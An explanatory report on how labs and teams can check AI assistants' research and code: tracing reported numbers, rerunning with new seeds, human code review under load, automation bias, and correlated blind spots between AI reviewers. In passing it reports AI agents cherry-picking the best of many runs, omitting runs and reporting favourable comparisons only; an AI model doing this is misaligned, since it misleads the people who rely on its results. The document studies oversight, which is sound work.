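Suppose nine relevant words surround the number in the paper. A log entry with four words, all of them among the nine, scores 4 ÷ √(9 × 9) ≈ 0.44. An entry with eight words that shares only one scores 1 ÷ √(9 × 16) ≈ 0.08, which is below the program's threshold of 0.12. The program also repeats the search with ten slightly altered values, such as 0.4581 and 0.4585 in place of 0.4583. It accepts the real value only if that value scores higher than all ten.

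Human annotators agreed that 78 of the 85 numbers the program accepted (92%) came from the right source. But the program accepted only about a quarter of all the numbers, and the annotators could trace more than half of the rest. A number the program does not accept therefore needs a person to check it, and its failure is not evidence of misconduct. A language model given the same evidence traced more numbers correctly, but it also accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

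Most labs can make tracing easier before the work starts. Every run should save its results with the dataset, the measure, the code version and a run number, and a script should fill in the paper's tables from those files. Someone should also compare the logs with the original plan. That comparison would have exposed Claude Fable's four missing runs, and it would also show when an agent ran an experiment thirty times and reported only one of the runs.

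Once the source is clear, the lab should rerun the experiment from a clean state, with a fresh copy of the code, the original data and none of the agent's saved results. If the program was copying predictions from an earlier run, it will fail or give a different answer. A clean rerun may still reproduce a number that the agent wrote directly into the code. To check for this, the lab can shuffle the correct answers in the test data and run the scoring again. If the score barely changes, it probably does not depend on the data.

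Agents can do much of this rerunning. Anthropic cites CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce its results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and came close to a perfect score fifteen months later. But a rerun also repeats every bad choice in the analysis. If the original analysis used the test set to pick a model, the rerun will produce the same inflated score.

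To check a model that an agent has tuned, the lab needs data that the agent has never seen. It should set these data aside before the agent starts and have someone else run the finished model on them, as Zhong and colleagues did. The agent should not get the score back and try again, because after enough attempts it will in effect have tuned the model on the hidden data too. If new data are easy to collect, collecting them after the agent has finished is safer still.

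The next check is to vary the seed, the number that starts a program's random choices. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a study by Owen (2026) in which agents did many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best one for each dataset and barely mentioned the selection. Without it, little of the claimed improvement remained.

In an invented example, an agent reports 84.1% accuracy for a new method, against 82.0% for the old one. The lab reruns the new method with five new seeds and gets 82.3%, 81.6%, 83.0%, 81.9% and 82.7%. The average is 82.3%, so the improvement shrinks from 2.1 points to 0.3, which is small compared with the differences between seeds. The lab also needs to run the old method with new seeds, or the comparison will be unfair to the new one.

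A result can be stable across seeds and still hold for only one dataset. In one of the projects that Lee and colleagues examined, GPT-5.6 Sol's method beat the baseline when trained on 80% of the data but did worse than the baseline when trained on all of it. The method also did worse on all three materials chosen to test whether it transferred. The agent acknowledged these shortfalls and wrote the paper anyway, but a reader who looked only at the favourable comparison would draw the wrong conclusion.

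A conclusion may not follow from the results even when all the numbers are correct. In the study by Zhong and colleagues, one of the largest gains was on a model of electric power grids, where Claude reduced a measure of imbalance by 64.4%, partly by training the model directly on a version of that measure. This is a legitimate technique, but an engineer would want to know whether the model's other predictions had also improved before using it on a real grid. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* notes that simulation code can also run without errors while solving the wrong equations.

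Automated judges are weaker at assessing a paper's scientific quality and impact than at checking whether it met its stated goal. Lee and colleagues' automated judge was compared with scientists who read AI agents' follow-ups to the scientists' own papers. It matched all 41 of the scientists' verdicts on whether a paper had met its stated goal. On quality and impact, it matched only about two thirds of the criticisms that its criteria covered. For example, one scientist objected that a paper summarised earlier work without using it to motivate the new method, but the judge had rated the paper's use of the literature as substantive.

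Specialists often need to see the raw data before they can judge an assistant's results. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026) watched ten biologists use Claude Science, an agent for scientific analysis, on their own tissue images. All ten inspected images to judge the agent's work, and eight had trouble following what it was doing. The agent made 75 plots and other visualizations, none interactive, and four of the biologists left it to look at the data in napari, an image viewer they could control.

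One biologist had asked the agent to check a segmentation, the step that draws a boundary around each cell. The agent returned plots and counts of suspicious cells, but these couldn't show whether a boundary followed the edge of a real cell. The study recorded how the biologists checked the work but not how many errors they caught, so it doesn't show whether napari made them more accurate. It still makes sense for a lab's agent to save results in a format that the scientist's usual viewer can open, and for the scientist to look at them there before reading the agent's interpretation.

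## What human reviewers catch and miss

Nearly every check described so far needs a person at some point to read a code change, look at a plot or decide if a warning is real. An assistant gives the same number of people more to check. One software company's records show in detail how its reviewers coped.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company that sells software to businesses set its engineers a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company put no limit on their use of AI coding tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

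They couldn't simply compare developers who used AI with those who didn't, because the early adopters had already been much more productive before they adopted it. They instead compared each developer's monthly output after starting to use AI with the same developer's output before. They then removed any change that also appeared among colleagues whose use of AI had stayed the same:

log(pull requests) = developer's usual level + effect of using AI + effect of the calendar month + noise

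Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26 after adopting AI, while colleagues whose AI use didn't change go from 20 to 22. The estimated effect of AI is a factor of (26 ÷ 20) ÷ (22 ÷ 20) ≈ 1.18, an 18% gain. The colleagues' 10% rise might come from the pressure of the target, which everyone felt, so it cancels out. The method would fail if developers changed other habits in the month they adopted AI, such as by starting to work weekends. He and colleagues checked for this and found that extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

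By this method, output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and then kept rising with use. In April 2026, ten months after the announcement, the average developer opened 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. AI probably doesn't account for the whole doubling. The main estimate by He and colleagues is that AI had increased output by a factor of 1.46 by then. Two stricter methods gave average effects of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant. However, these methods tend to understate an effect that grows over time.

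The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to read on average. The typical pull request also got larger, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changed lines in the median pull request | 35 | 61 |
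| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. If the shares in the table apply to those dates, the number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

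A reviewer who approves a pull request without comment may still have read the code and found that the automated reviewer had already raised the same points. Part of the decline in human review was also deliberate, because late in the period the company began to approve some pull requests automatically after an AI review. Reviewers didn't seem to trust AI-written code more than other code. After adjusting for author, month and size, He and colleagues found that pull requests labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merge. Overload and company policy therefore explain the decline better than misplaced trust does.

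Careful review also became slower. Before the surge, 90% of the pull requests that received a written human comment were merged within about 63 hours of the first commit. That figure rose to 114 hours at the peak and was still about 73 in 2026. Company-wide merge times recovered mainly because more pull requests received no written human comment.

Studies of open-source projects disagree about whether human review is declining. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests written by a person with an AI agent had no outside review or comment, compared with about 20% of those written by people alone. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that the share of merged agent pull requests without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the level for human-written ones, about 14%, by early 2026. The studies disagree partly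 about whether a developer who checks her own agent's code counts as a reviewer.

### Two readings of a flat revert rate

As human review declined at this company, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. That share also didn't rise for individual developers after they adopted AI. If human review had been catching many serious faults, we would expect reverts to have increased.

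Quality may have held up, and He and colleagues have some further evidence for this. They checked how often a developer opened a bug fix in the same repository in the week after merging a pull request. Bug fixes were 5.3 percentage points more common after AI-written pull requests, but new features were also 4.8 points more common, so the developers were more active in general, not just fixing more bugs.

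Alternatively, these measures may be too coarse to show a moderate decline. After about 45% of pull requests, the author opened a bug fix within a week, so most of these fixes probably had nothing to do with the earlier pull request. The test also misses fixes by colleagues. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold with AI use, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. Without access to the company's issue tracker, He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

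The revert rate can also stay flat while quality falls. Suppose 10 faults escape per 100 changes, and developers revert one of the faulty changes and repair the other nine with later changes. The revert rate is 1%. If weaker review then lets 12 faults escape, but agents make repairs so quick that developers still revert only one change, the rate stays at 1% although a fifth more faults have reached users. Rapid growth in pull requests can also hide a decline, because new pull requests add to the total immediately, while any reverts come later.

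The flat rate is good evidence against a collapse in quality, which is all that He and colleagues claim. It doesn't show that the automated reviewers were as good as the human reviewers they replaced. Human review may never have prevented many reverts, since most review comments concern readability and structure rather than functional faults. If so, the harm from less review would appear slowly, as code that is harder to change, and none of these measures would detect it.

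The company could get a better answer by having people fully review a random sample of the pull requests that would otherwise skip human review. The faults they found would show what the automated reviewers miss.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than the evidence warrants. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that it leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by changing correct code because an AI reviewer flagged it as faulty. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it.

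People's bias towards accepting AI output varies with the task, the interface and how accountable they are, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. Code review also makes accepting easier than objecting, because approving a change takes one click while rejecting it means finding and explaining the problem.

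People can also trust a machine too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) gave members of the public and people at West Point, the US military academy, an identification task, then showed them AI advice that sometimes contradicted their answer. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted wrong advice. But the experiment measured only errors of commission, not what people miss when the AI gives no advice. An engineer who distrusts every AI comment may still not look closely at a file that has none.

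Holding people responsible for their checking may help. In *Automation Bias, Accountability, and Verification Behaviors* (1996), Mosier and colleagues had students and commercial pilots fly simulated flights with automated aids. In both groups, people who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. The study compared people by how accountable they felt, so part of the difference may be that careful people feel more accountable. The result still suggests a risk for a team in which the author assumes that the reviewer will check the code, and the reviewer assumes that the AI already has. Naming one person who must be able to explain why each change is safe takes little effort, but it won't help if that person has too many changes to check carefully.

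### Planted errors in code review

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested how well 29 developers, with a median of ten years' programming experience, could find 48 problems planted in 12 small programs. The problems included logic bugs, duplicated code and documentation that didn't match the code. Developers reviewed some programs unaided and others starting from a ChatGPT review, which they could edit or delete.

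ChatGPT's reviews identified 42% of the planted problems on average. The developers found a median of 50% without these reviews and 50% with them. If the developers had searched just as thoroughly as before, and if what they missed had been unrelated to what ChatGPT missed, the combined catch rate would have been about

1 − (1 − 0.50) × (1 − 0.42) = 71%

Some of the gap between 50% and 71% could arise because problems that are hard for ChatGPT are also hard for people. But the developers who started from ChatGPT's review also seem to have searched less widely. They mostly commented on lines it had already flagged, and together they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for those who worked alone. They found few planted problems beyond those ChatGPT had listed, which is consistent with errors of omission.

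Developers kept 89% of ChatGPT's comments on average, and their final reviews were much longer. The extra problems they reported were mostly minor. ChatGPT missed some serious problems, such as a function that should have converted numbers to base 16 but used base 8. Its reviews saved no time because the developers had to read each comment and check it against the code.

In a third condition, Tufano and colleagues gave developers a review that listed every planted problem and told them a machine had written it. Developers usually kept the whole list. This shows that people accept good advice, but the experiment included no list of false problems, so we can't tell how often they would have accepted bad advice.

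The ChatGPT model was from the GPT-4 generation, and current AI reviewers would probably find more than 42%. If so, the same human behaviour would do less damage because fewer errors would remain for people to miss, though those errors might be harder to find. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one bug in each of several Python functions and gave them to AI reviewers. Claude caught all five textbook bugs, such as a wrong rule for leap years, in every run. Detection of bugs that depended on knowledge of a particular business or field ranged from 0% to 100%. One function used the wrong method to estimate values between known interest rates, and all five AI reviews declared the method correct and raised a different concern. People who know the field should therefore spend their time on bugs of this kind, although these small tests did not measure whether people would catch them.

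Little other evidence of this type exists for human reviewers of code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) relies on Tufano's experiment when it warns against trusting AI reviews too much. It also cites an industry study of 4,335 pull requests, in which developers acted on many automated comments but pull requests took longer on average to close. No published experiment seems to have measured how many planted errors experienced engineers find in the work of current coding agents.

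*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), a study of teaching videos, gives a rough comparison from another field. Twelve experts scored the videos themselves, then saw an AI system's scores and explanations. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. The experts had been told that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores. They caught 55% of the errors that were off by four points, but only 29% of those off by two.

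The experts rarely changed their own scores after seeing the AI's. They revised 21% of their scores where there was a planted error and 17% where the AI was correct. Scoring first may have protected them from bad advice but also made them ignore good advice. Judging a lesson is more subjective than finding a bug, so the 44% can't be used to predict what a code reviewer would catch.

### The skill that checking requires

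Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation can make the operator's job harder. Designers automate the parts they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

People are bad at both monitoring an automated process and taking over when it fails. They can't pay close attention for long when almost nothing happens. Taking over requires skills that people keep only through practice, and automation takes away that practice. Automated systems tend to fail in unusual situations, so operators need the most skill just when they have had the least chance to maintain it. Bainbridge noted that the first people to supervise an automated plant still have the skills they learned by running it manually, but the next generation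 won't.

Most senior engineers who review AI-written code today learned by writing their own, so current studies may overestimate how well people will review code in ten years. Comparing code reviewers to plant operators has limits, because a reviewer can take an afternoon to understand a change, while an operator may have minutes. But a reviewer still has to understand the code well enough to notice what is wrong with it.

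Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether using an AI assistant interferes with learning coding skills. They randomly assigned 52 developers to complete two tasks with or without AI. The tasks used Trio, a Python library that was new to the developers and helps a program do several things at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes, then took a quiz without AI on finding bugs, reading code and understanding the library's main ideas, all skills that reviewers need.

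The group with AI scored 17% lower on the quiz and was not significantly faster. Some participants spent over 30% of the available time writing questions to the assistant. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because it ran into errors and had to resolve them without help. They watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with AI into six groups by how they had used it.

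| How participants used the assistant | Time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then worked to understand the code | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it do all the coding | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then left all the coding to it | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 31 min | 24% |

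The people who gave the assistant the whole task finished soonest but learned little. Those who had it write the code and then studied that code took only 4.5 minutes longer and scored more than twice as high. The groups were small, because only 26 people had AI, and participants chose how to use it. More curious people may have asked more questions, and they might have scored well anyway.

Random assignment makes the overall difference between the two groups more reliable. Both researchers did the work at Anthropic, which sells a coding assistant and so has no obvious interest in this result. But the trial tested learning over about half an hour with an older chat assistant. It doesn't show whether experienced engineers lose skills they already have, or whether lower quiz scores lead to more errors getting past review. A team that wants its junior engineers to become reviewers still has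 good reason to let them write and debug some code themselves, and to have them explain the code their AI assistants write.

### Five review practices and the evidence for them

Several practices may make human review more effective. Experiments support forming an expectation before looking at the work and give some support to asking for evidence, but they mostly studied other kinds of decisions. Observational research supports keeping changes smaller. No one seems to have directly tested rederiving a key result or limiting reviewer load in AI-assisted work.

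*Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that people over-rely on an AI less when they are asked to decide before seeing its recommendation. A code reviewer can apply this by reading the request before the code and writing down what the change must do and where it could go wrong. For the Claude Code bug described earlier, a reviewer might have written "clears old reasoning once after an idle hour, then keeps everything", which would have suggested testing the second turn after the break. A team that also uses an AI reviewer can hide the AI's comments until the human reviewer has submitted their own. Tufano and colleagues suggest this order but did not test it.

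People may dislike working this way. Hugie and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. So a team shouldn't judge the practice only by whether its reviewers like it.

Making a judgment before seeing the AI's answer doesn't help when the person and the AI make the same mistake. Hugie and colleagues cite a study by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI estimate. The experts gave an inaccurate AI estimate more weight when their own estimate was wrong in the same direction.

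Reviewers can ask an assistant for evidence instead of an explanation, because it can write a convincing explanation for a wrong answer. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were correct. But Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations can reduce over-reliance when they make checking worth the effort.

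These results suggest asking the assistant for something that a person can check quickly. For a bug fix, the assistant should supply a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new, which the reviewer can run on both versions in a few minutes. For a data analysis, it should supply the raw measurements behind the main figure, and for a claim about a library's behaviour, the relevant passage of the documentation. No experiment in code review has compared asking for this kind of evidence with asking for an explanation. The evidence can also be incomplete, since the assistant's test may cover only the case that the assistant considered.

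*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* notes that earlier research links the size of a change and its spread across files to reviewers' workload and the faults they find. Splitting an agent's work into smaller pull requests is reasonable to try, though that research doesn't show that it would help reviewers catch a larger share of faults. At the company that doubled its output, the median AI-written pull request changed 66 lines, compared with 41 for other pull requests.

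When a change is split up for review, each part has to make sense on its own. If an agent renames a function in 40 files and also changes how the function rounds numbers, the renaming should be one pull request and the rounding another. A reviewer can then scan the first quickly and spend ten minutes on the second. Splitting the same work into four arbitrary parts would only make the rounding change harder to find.

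**Rederiving one key result.** Here a person works out an important number by a different route, without looking at the assistant's calculation. Suppose an agent simulates a steel bar that is fixed at one end and carries a load of 100 N at the other. The bar is 0.5 m long, 20 mm wide and 10 mm thick. The agent reports that the end drops by 3.1 mm. An engineer can check this with a standard formula:

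drop = force × length³ ÷ (3 × stiffness of steel × I), where I = width × thickness³ ÷ 12

With a stiffness of 200 GPa, the answer is 12.5 mm. Swapping the width and the thickness in the formula gives the agent's figure. The simulation would have run without an error message, and its coloured picture of a bending bar would have looked fine.

One such calculation won't check the rest of the report, so the engineer should choose a number that the decision depends on. She also needs to know the formula, or at least roughly what answer to expect. This is one reason to keep practising calculations that an assistant could do faster.

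The main reason to limit each reviewer's load is that reviewers have limited time. At the company He and colleagues studied, doubling the load produced more silent approvals from the median reviewer but no more commented reviews. Evidence that time pressure worsens automation bias is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study in computational pathology, notes that earlier research disagrees on this point.

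Suppose a team has five reviewers who can each read four changes a day carefully, and its agents produce 35 changes a day. The team can review 20 and must delay the other 15, merge them after automated checks alone, or stop asking for them. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may merge without human review, and tracking the code that people no longer review. If the team makes no decision, the reviewers will probably approve the extra 15 without reading them properly. It would be better to mark those changes as unread, so that anyone who later investigates a fault knows that no person checked the code.

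## Choosing checks that do not share the assistant's mistakes

A team whose reviewers can't read every change has to rely on automated checks for the rest. Adding a second check, such as another AI reviewer, helps much less if it misses the same errors as the first.

### What a second checker adds

Suppose two checkers each miss 30% of the errors in some code. If their misses are unrelated, the second checker misses 30% of the errors that got past the first, so 9% of all errors get past both. If their misses are correlated, more errors get through:

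share that both miss = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the share of errors that each checker misses, and p² is the share that both would miss by chance. The correlation r is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when both checkers miss exactly the same errors. Correlation can add at most p × (1 − p) to p². At r = 1, the formula gives p² + p − p² = p, so 30% of errors still get through and the second checker catches nothing that the first missed.

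At r = 0.5, both checkers miss the same 19.5% of errors (0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21), more than twice the 9% expected if their misses were unrelated. The second checker misses 30% of all errors but 65% of those that got past the first (19.5 ÷ 30). A lab that measured the second checker's catch rate on a general set of errors would therefore badly overestimate how many of the first checker's misses it would catch.

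Two checkers can have correlated misses without influencing each other, because some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose each checker misses 10% of the easy errors and 50% of the hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common. Each checker then misses 30% overall. Even if their misses are unrelated within each group, 1% of the easy errors and 25% of the hard ones get past both checkers, or 13% of all errors. That corresponds to a correlation (r) of about 0.19.

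A reviewer can also share a blind spot with the assistant that wrote the code. The reviewer's catch rate on other people's errors would then overstate the share of the assistant's errors that the reviewer catches.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Engineers faced the problem of shared mistakes long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently.

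Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared their results with a reference program's.

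The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 126 times, given their failure rates. This happened 1,255 times, and on two of the tests eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when numbers are rounded. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused these mistakes. The common faults they analysed all occurred at both universities, so keeping the teams apart hadn't prevented them.

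Most of the programmers had little professional experience, and the programs were short, so the tenfold excess may not hold elsewhere. But the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also contained several of the common faults. Knight and Leveson concluded that voting may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry test. Across a million tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with the 115 times expected if their failures were independent. Many programs made the same mistake of calculating the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which can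 be much smaller when the points form a long, flat triangle.

Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three programs and took the majority answer. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, which they see as strong support for the method. But one program caused more than half of all the failures, and without it the average single program failed only about 173 times. Voting easily removes a fault that only one program has, but it can't remove the circle mistake when two of the three programs share it. The worst groups still failed 419 times.

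*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested majority voting on a wider set of tasks, using 224 programming-contest problems and twelve models, most of them small or fairly old. Voting among three programs from the same model achieved 27% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 44% for programs from different models. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or an unconventional solution made almost no difference, so rewording the prompt is a poor way to get an independent second opinion.

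### Models with the same blind spots

Language models also agree on wrong answers when they aren't writing code. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one leaderboard's 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

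Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than otherwise similar models from different companies. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, whoever made them.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions. One wrong option can be especially tempting, and a mistake in the answer key would make models that answered correctly appear to share an error. The 60% can't be used as r in the formula, because it measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, not how often they fail on the same question.

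In the most striking case, a model from Google and one from Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. A lab that used one to check the other would have gained almost nothing, and could not have predicted this from the company names.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that is closer to r. The simplest version of their measure is

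similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

where two models agree if both are right or both are wrong. Two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate agree on 82% of questions by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 91%, the similarity is 0.09 ÷ 0.18 = 0.5. When the two error rates are equal, as here, this number is exactly r. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probability that each model gives to each answer.

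Nine models then judged other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67%, but on a multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%.

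In a separate comparison of 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the trend may have changed since. More accurate checkers can still let fewer errors through, even if their mistakes are more correlated. If two checkers each miss 30% of errors and the correlation between their misses is 0.3, about 15% of errors get past both. If better models each miss only 10% but the correlation rises to 0.6, about 6% get past both, compared with 1% if their misses were independent.

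A model seems to be especially poor at checking its own work. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), researchers tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems, from Sudoku to science questions. They measured a checker's value as

gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and a checker accepts 54 of the correct answers and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. Of the 66 accepted answers, 82% are correct, a gain of 22 points over the model without the checker. If the checker accepts 30 of the wrong answers instead, the gain is only 4 points.

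Checking helped least when models checked their own answers and most when the checker came from another model family. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. Checking helped most in mathematics and logic puzzles, where confirming a solution can be easier than finding one. It helped less with factual questions, since a checker that lacks the relevant fact can't correct the answer.

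Hiding who wrote an answer doesn't solve this. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, found that every model tested was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer itself, even though it wasn't told which model wrote the answer. Luthra and colleagues withheld the senders' names when models classified the messages from their X-ray experiment. This sensibly guards against favouritism, but it can't make a model detect a mistake it would have made itself.

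### A reviewer from another developer

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) gives the most direct estimate of how much a reviewer from another developer adds. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, with 150 planted errors. Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then each reviewed them in new sessions, without seeing the earlier conversation.

| Reviews | Planted errors found, out of 150 |
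|---|---|
| One by Claude | 56 |
| One by GPT-5.4 | 64 |
| Two by Claude | 64 |
| One by each | 85 |

Claude and GPT-5.4 together found 57% of the errors, while two Claude reviews found 43%. Claude and GPT-5.4 missed the same 65 errors, compared with about 54 expected if their misses had been unrelated, which gives a correlation (r) of about 0.31. If two checkers each missed 30% of errors with the same correlation, about 15.5% of errors would get past both.

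GPT-5.4 was also the better reviewer here, which explains part of the improvement. On the pieces that allow the comparison, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from a third developer, scored no better than Claude did on its own work, so the second reviewer has to be good at finding errors as well as different.

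The best reviewer may also depend on the material. On a score that combines catch rate and false alarms, Claude was slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 on code (40.7% to 37.2%) but far behind on the tutorials (24.5% to 42.1%). Reviewers from other developers also raised a characteristic false alarm, reporting that a tool or feature did not exist, apparently because they had not learned about it in training.

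This is a single-author preprint with several weaknesses. A program matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors by line numbers and keywords, and nobody checked the matches by hand. The answer key was in Korean, but many of Claude's comments were in English, so the program may have missed some matches. Claude's three runs also varied a lot, finding 56, 37 and 29 errors. Still, across the available combinations of runs, every mixed pair found more errors than any pair of Claude reviews. A reviewer from another developer probably helps, but I don't expect it to be close to an independent check.

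A lab can measure how much reviewers' misses overlap on its own work by planting errors and recording which ones each reviewer finds. It should choose the second reviewer by how many of the errors missed by the first that reviewer catches. Suppose the current reviewer misses 40 of 100 planted errors. One candidate finds 65 of the 100, including 10 of those 40, and another finds 50, including 20 of the 40. The second candidate is the better addition despite finding fewer errors overall, because the two reviewers together would catch 80 errors instead of 70.

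### Tests

Some checks, such as tests, don't depend on any model's judgement. A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. A pass shows that the program gave the expected result for that input in that environment, regardless of how persuasive the code's author was or whether a reviewer has the same blind spots.

Tests often cover too little. If a program passes all of n random tests, one can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3 ÷ n, which is 1.5% for 200 tests. The worst program in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed on almost 1% of inputs, and a program like that has about a 14% chance of passing 200 random tests.

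For a failure rate below one in a billion, the same rule requires three billion tests without a failure. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical testing can't establish reliability at life-critical levels. They add that experiments can't justify assuming that different versions of a program fail independently at those levels, so running several versions doesn't avoid the problem.

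The expected output can also be wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems that AI developers have used to compare coding models. Each problem comes with tests that a model's solution must pass. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that it had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

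The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that models often failed. It amounts to about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the 500, which is still enough to distort a comparison between models that all score highly. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so a pass may partly reflect memory.

When an assistant writes both the code and its tests, a test that accepts wrong code is a greater risk than one that rejects correct code, because someone will investigate a failure but a pass attracts no attention. Suppose a customer may return a product up to and including day 30, but the assistant understands this as fewer than 30 days. It writes the code that way, then writes a test that expects the program to refuse a return on day 30, so the test passes despite the error.

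Someone other than the assistant should supply a test's expected results, preferably before the assistant starts, so that the test does not repeat the assistant's mistakes. These results could come from the customer's examples, a hand calculation or a trusted older program. When exact answers are hard to get, a test can check a property that every correct answer must have. For example, a sorted list must contain the same items as the original, and a simulation of a closed system must conserve energy.

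A lab can check its tests by making small deliberate changes to the code, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and counting how many make a test fail. The tests in Nogueira and colleagues' study detected 86.1% of such changes. Some of the undetected changes made no difference to the output. This method finds gaps in the tests, but it won't expose the mistake about day 30, because the tests make the same mistake as the code.

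### Machine-checked proofs

A proof can cover every possible input, which tests rarely can. In Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, the user writes a theorem and its proof in formal notation, and a small program checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. The checker works the same way whether a mathematician or a language model wrote the proof, and it rejects a faulty argument even if the argument would convince a reader.

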